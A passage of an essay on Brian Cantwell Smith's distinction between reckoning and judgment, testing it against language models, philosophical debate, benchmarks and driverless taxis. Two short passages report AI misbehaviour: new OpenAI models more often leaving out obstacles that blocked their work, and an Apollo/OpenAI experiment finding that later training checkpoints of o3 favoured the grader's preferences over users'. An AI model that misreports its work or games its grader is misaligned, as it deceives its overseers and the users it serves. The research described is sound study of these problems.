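The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that critics of AI are defending words such as "understanding" and "intelligence" that they never properly defined. This objection applies less to Smith than to most critics, because he sets out conditions for judgment. However, it is hard to tell whether anything meets those conditions.

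### What would show that a machine has judgment?

Keer asked her readers whether Smith was describing a mechanism or only a vision. David Chapman, who had not read the book, guessed that Smith's main point was that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean, although nothing can really be about the world without such caring. Chapman added that this might be all Smith had to say, but that it was right and important. Keer replied that she saw a few concrete insights and a broader view of what AI lacks.

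The USB stick example is a concrete insight that can be turned into a test. Checking the serial number would not be enough for Smith, since the trickster could duplicate that too. If that happened and someone later showed the computer a video of the swap, a computer that identified the stick only by its number could not represent what went wrong, because the number matched. A system that distinguished the stick from its description would withdraw its report that the copy had succeeded, conclude that the file was on the wrong stick even though every check had passed, and try to find out where the right one had gone. To rule out a canned response, the testers could use deceptions that the designers had not foreseen.

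Smith's own words allow for this kind of evidence. He says that representation enables systems to "behave appropriately toward" things beyond their immediate causal reach, and people can observe behaviour. His coffee cup example also suggests testing whether a system notices that its categories are at fault when observations do not fit them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach to its own account of intelligence, listing features of thinking that people and machines might share and giving a "diagnostic signature" for each. The signature of learning by trial and revision is a record of failed attempts, not just a polished result.

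Caring is much harder to test. One could check whether a system sticks to an unwelcome truth when a convenient falsehood would earn it a higher score, which is close to what Smith means by going "to bat for the truth". Even if it did, a sceptic could attribute the behaviour to its training. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model can defend a judgment only by producing more statistically plausible text. If so, nothing a model wrote could answer the sceptic or be evidence that it had judgment. Smith did not commit himself to this conclusion, which would be hard to reconcile with his view that genuinely intelligent machines are possible.

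Lemelin's article suggests why the conditions are hard to test separately. He rejects what he calls additive views, on which a system comes to understand by gaining one more component while the rest of it stays the same. In his account, caring transforms all of a system's other abilities. Smith may well have seen it this way too. But if caring changes everything else a system does, a system without it ought to behave differently in some way. If no difference ever appeared, the lack of caring might still matter to a philosopher, but it would give a hospital no reason to expect worse decisions.

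Without an agreed test for judgment, anyone can claim that a system has it. Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026), in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, propose connecting language models to a programming platform that checks their output against formal rules, and say this would take software from "reckoning" to "systemic 'judgement'". They leave empirical evaluation for later. Smith's conditions are clear enough to reject this claim as it stands, because a program can satisfy every formal rule and still be wrong about the world.

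### When a score makes itself true

Deference to the world, one of Smith's more testable conditions, becomes problematic when a system helps create the facts it reports. Hauser's example is credit scores, which have become part of social reality, so deferring to the world increasingly means deferring to algorithms and their output.

Suppose a lender turns down an applicant because of a low score. Her low score is now a fact about the world, and the next lender who looks it up will report it correctly. The score was supposed to predict a different fact, whether she would have repaid the loan, but nobody finds out because she never received it. If the refusal pushes her towards more expensive credit and she then misses a payment, her record will seem to confirm the original score.

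Smith did not answer Hauser, but his article for Scientific American contains the beginnings of an answer. He wrote that judgment holds ways of registering the world to account, as well as particular claims made within them. A lender with judgment would therefore ask whether the score does justice to the people it describes, as well as whether the number is correct. To find out, the lender would have to act against the score, for example by lending to some applicants with failing scores and seeing how many repay.

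## How the argument has fared against later AI

Smith's forecast can now be checked against a good deal of evidence. Philosophers and AI researchers who know his work have said whether language models changed their minds. Companies and outside researchers have measured what the models can do. Driverless taxis have put to a practical test one of his more specific claims, about city traffic. The opinions mostly help to clarify what the forecast meant, since a sympathetic reader can endorse it and still be wrong. Tests show what a system does under set conditions, but seldom why. The taxis' safety record comes closest to a direct answer, provided one also accounts for the help they get from people.

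### What Smith's readers make of language models

In February 2026 the University of Toronto held a Festschrift symposium in Smith's honour. The university's Faculty of Information reported that the question of the day was "Does AI give a damn?" Melanie Mitchell answered no in her address, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She quoted Smith's claim that no approach to AI had begun to deal with how to build judgment, and said that it "remains true today". She mentioned recent progress, including gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation, but counted all of it as reckoning.

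Smith held that finding objects in the world is an achievement of intelligence. Mitchell's main argument is that language models get their categories from people, who have already done this work and hand the models the world "on a silver platter" in the form of text. Someone who writes that an island lies north of a channel has already decided what to count as an island, and a model that learns from the sentence takes on that decision.

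This complicates Smith's history of AI. He credited second-wave systems with starting from the aerial photograph of Georgian Bay instead of the map, but a model trained on text starts from a vast number of human descriptions, which are more like maps, and many of them conflict. Mitchell is surely right about where the categories come from. It is less clear how much follows from that, because people also get most of their categories from other people, as when a child learns "island" from adults. Smith also required that a thinker be able to notice when a category is failing, and a model could in principle do that with an inherited category.

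Mitchell comes closer to this requirement with a story from a Sesame Street book, which she found in a 2021 paper on AI benchmarks by Deb Raji and others. Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms, he reaches a door labelled "Everything Else", which opens onto the outdoors. Mitchell says that however much text a system learns from, some things will be left out, and AI cannot yet deal with them reliably. Unlike her point about categories, this one could become less true from year to year.

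Mitchell also holds that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith had argued that understanding requires a sense of self, because nobody can take an object to be an object without taking herself to be a knower. Mitchell presents this part of her case as her own view and does not propose a way to check it.

Another speaker, the AI and consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere, thought that language models were not "outrunning Brian's critique" but fulfilling it, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Information's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026). A system that gets much better at calculation and still doesn't care about anything does fit Smith's description of reckoning better than the systems of 2019 did. But if every gain in ability counts as fulfilment, no system could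 ever outrun the critique. The speakers were also Smith's friends and former students, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, a friend who disagreed with Smith, has since gone beyond saying that chatbots understand language and argued in a lecture that they have subjective experiences, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

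Smith seems to have kept his position. According to his University of Toronto obituary, he acknowledged the startling results of large language models but maintained that judgment comes from a particular relationship to the world that machines do not have. The obituary paraphrases him and does not make clear whether any feature of language models made him doubt his view.

Smith's last book, *Computational Reflections*, has an endorsement from Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, one of the best-known first-wave programs, and later criticized that approach. On the Penguin Random House page for the book, Winograd says that generative AI "produces coherent hallucinations from tokens" (the pieces of text a model works with). He concludes that this limits its suitability for roles that need understanding, care and responsibility. The endorsement is too short to argue the point, and it restates Smith's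 rule for use more than it supports it.

### Arguments that models cannot judge

In *The Human and the Mechanical*, the linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024) start from Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment and ask what a person does in asserting something. Someone who says "It is raining" has judged that the sentence is true, and anyone can check by looking out of the window. The judgment draws on evidence about the world and on the speaker's own beliefs and preferences, which is why people distinguish "John must be at home" from "I hope that John is at home". Giannakidou and Mari think ChatGPT has neither kind of evidence and therefore cannot believe anything, which means it cannot hold a false belief or lie either.

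Giannakidou and Mari's point about the world is less convincing now, because a model that can consult a weather station or a camera has a kind of access to it. Their point about beliefs and preferences is close to Smith's condition that a system must care, and it has the same difficulties. They also go further than Smith when they say that AI can never be more than a calculating machine because it is inanimate, since he thought a machine with judgment was possible.

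*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, replies to the weather station example by arguing that search and other tools make a model's answers look more reliable without giving it the means to evaluate them. The paper describes text generation as a random walk in which the model, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and continues from there. Nothing in this procedure separates a true continuation from a false one.

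This accurately describes how a model picks its next token, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is where any understanding would have to be. One could also describe a doctor's speech as a series of words, each more or less probable given the ones before, without learning whether she knows medicine.

Their comparison with search engines is more useful. A search engine returned a list of documents and left people to decide which to believe. A chatbot returns one fluent answer, and the reader may never see that the sources disagreed. Smith complained that image classifiers reduce a detailed picture to a single label, and a chatbot does something similar to a body of writing. His second fear was that people will come to expect less of human thought. The comparison suggests how this might happen, since people who no longer have to compare sources get less practice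 at it.

### The case for machine minds

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give the fullest recent defence of the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They object to a common argument in which a critic describes how a language model works, calls it "just autocomplete", and concludes that it understands nothing. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, they point out, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. They would presumably say the same about the random walk.

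Cappelen and Dever start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They then add assumptions about how mental abilities are connected, such as that something that answers a question typically knows the answer and wants to give it. From these they conclude that ChatGPT is a full agent with beliefs, desires and knowledge. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description of it as "on par with humans".

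Cappelen and Dever's book lists Haugeland in its bibliography but not Smith, so it is not a direct reply to Smith, but two of its arguments apply to his position. The first concerns Haugeland's claim that a computer's states have only the meaning people give them. Cappelen and Dever ask how a person, Alex, can think that quarks come in three colours. She learned the words "quark" and "colour" from other people, and her thought is about quarks because the word already referred to them. Even her visual perceptions get their content partly from evolution, which also happened outside her. On this argument, if ChatGPT's states lack meaning of their own because their meaning came from outside, the same should be true of Alex's thoughts.

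This works well against Mitchell's "silver platter", if that is read as an argument that inherited categories rule out understanding. It works less well against Smith, who asked whether the system now holds itself answerable to the thing it represents, and didn't object to its meanings coming from outside. If physicists found a mistake in Alex's belief about quarks, she would presumably give it up and try to work out what else had to change. Where ChatGPT got the word doesn't settle whether it does anything comparable.

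Their second argument is against the claim that nothing is good or bad for a language model. They say that ChatGPT has goals, such as answering questions helpfully, and that people could frustrate these goals by deleting it or training it on misinformation. They argue that how well a creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals, so ChatGPT's life can go better or worse. They reply to the possible objection that nothing changes for the model when it fails by arguing that a dead person's life can also go worse if a project she cared about collapses after her death, even though she never finds out.

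Smith could accept every step of this argument without changing his view, because he required that the difference between right and wrong matter *to* the system. Cappelen and Dever defend a kind of stake that a system can have without noticing it, which he would think insufficient. They also quote a list of wants that the model Claude gave when they asked, including a wish to correct its mistakes. The list is weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing could describe wants whether or not it had any.

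Cappelen and Dever say they are orders of magnitude more confident that ChatGPT understands questions than they are in their philosophical arguments. Critics of machine minds start from an equally firm position on the other side. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) holds that an agent with commitments must be able to take its actions as its own and answer for them, and that randomness in a model's output "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". It applies this even to models that compare several lines of reasoning before answering. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, a more capable model won't end the argument, though it may change which side people find natural.

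### What the models can now do

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of Mitchell's "everything else" than most benchmarks, because its tasks come from the labour market. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

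An agent can follow a brief exactly and still produce work no client would accept, so a good score requires at least some of what Smith meant by suiting the situation. His defenders can reply that the client has already decided what the project is, and that the agent still falls short on more than half of the projects. But the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, so it is risky to rest the case on the remaining failures. If Smith was forecasting that second-wave systems would not do open-ended professional work, the forecast is already failing.

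AI's recent results in mathematics challenge Smith's argument less than they may appear to. In October 2026 AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the first result came with a proof that a computer could check. Mathematical objects have sharp definitions, and a checked proof does not need to be compared with the world. In Smith's terms, these results are reckoning. The term fits imperfectly, since overturning an assumption that experts had built on looks a lot like questioning a conceptual scheme. But the hypothesis was stated in accepted mathematical terms, which the systems did not have to replace.

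Smith cared more about whether a system defers to the facts when they are inconvenient, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

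A missing file is a small version of Smith's leaping coffee cup. The world doesn't match the plan, and a worker with judgment would look into it or at least tell somebody. OpenAI found that adding instructions to its coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced omissions in reporting. This need not mean that the model doesn't care about the omissions and merely does as it is told, since employers also write reporting rules for people without anyone concluding that those people care about nothing.

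*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, is more informative because it separates two motives that usually produce the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that tries to serve its users therefore behaves like one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

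If Cappelen and Dever are right that a model's goals give it something at stake, the experiment suggests that training can make that stake a good score, which only represents success. A system that put the score ahead of actual success would fail Smith's condition of deference to the world. The experiment does not quite show such a failure, because it set the grader's wishes against other people's wishes rather than against the facts. It also used only one model, without the safety training that a released model would have.

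Experiments of this kind show what a system pursues when its possible aims conflict. Even if a model chose the facts over a higher score every time, that would not show that the facts mattered to it. A chess program persistently pursues checkmate, but few people think it minds losing. Cappelen and Dever would regard steady pursuit as good evidence of wanting, while Smith would ask for more. Observing more of the model's choices cannot settle this disagreement, because they disagree about what those choices are evidence of.

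### Can a car be safe without judgment?

Smith argued that driving a car safely in a city would take judgment, because it requires awareness of a world beyond the car's own representations. Paul Taylor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, replied that careful engineering might produce a car that was "safe enough, even if it doesn't really know what it is doing".

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the largest body of evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the taxis up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. This record favours Taylor on ordinary safety. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the study relied on crash reports that federal regulators require.

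A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to compare deaths, so it doesn't yet settle the question of rare disasters, which was important in comparing human and machine errors. Roughly 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, which means average driving over that distance would produce fewer than one death.

The taxis also have human help. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path while the software still does the driving. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars handled thousands of dark junctions but sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and cars stood blocking the streets. A defender of Smith can fairly say that Waymo hired people to supply some of the judgment in the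 system. But the workers answer only occasional questions, and the cars' low crash rate depends mostly on how they drive when nobody is advising them.

The best evidence for Smith's argument is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi's software classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the taxi drove on for about twenty feet with the woman underneath. Any human driver who knew that a person had just gone under the car would have stayed put or got out to look. The software misclassified the collision and acted without checking, which is just how Smith said reckoning would fail.

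A person who grasped the situation would have avoided that error, but so would a car with better sensors underneath and a rule to stay still after hitting someone. Waymo has had failures too, and in December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Engineers can fix each such fault once they know about it. Smith would say that there will always be more faults. Taylor only has to show that they become rare enough, and the injury figures for Waymo's cars so far support him.
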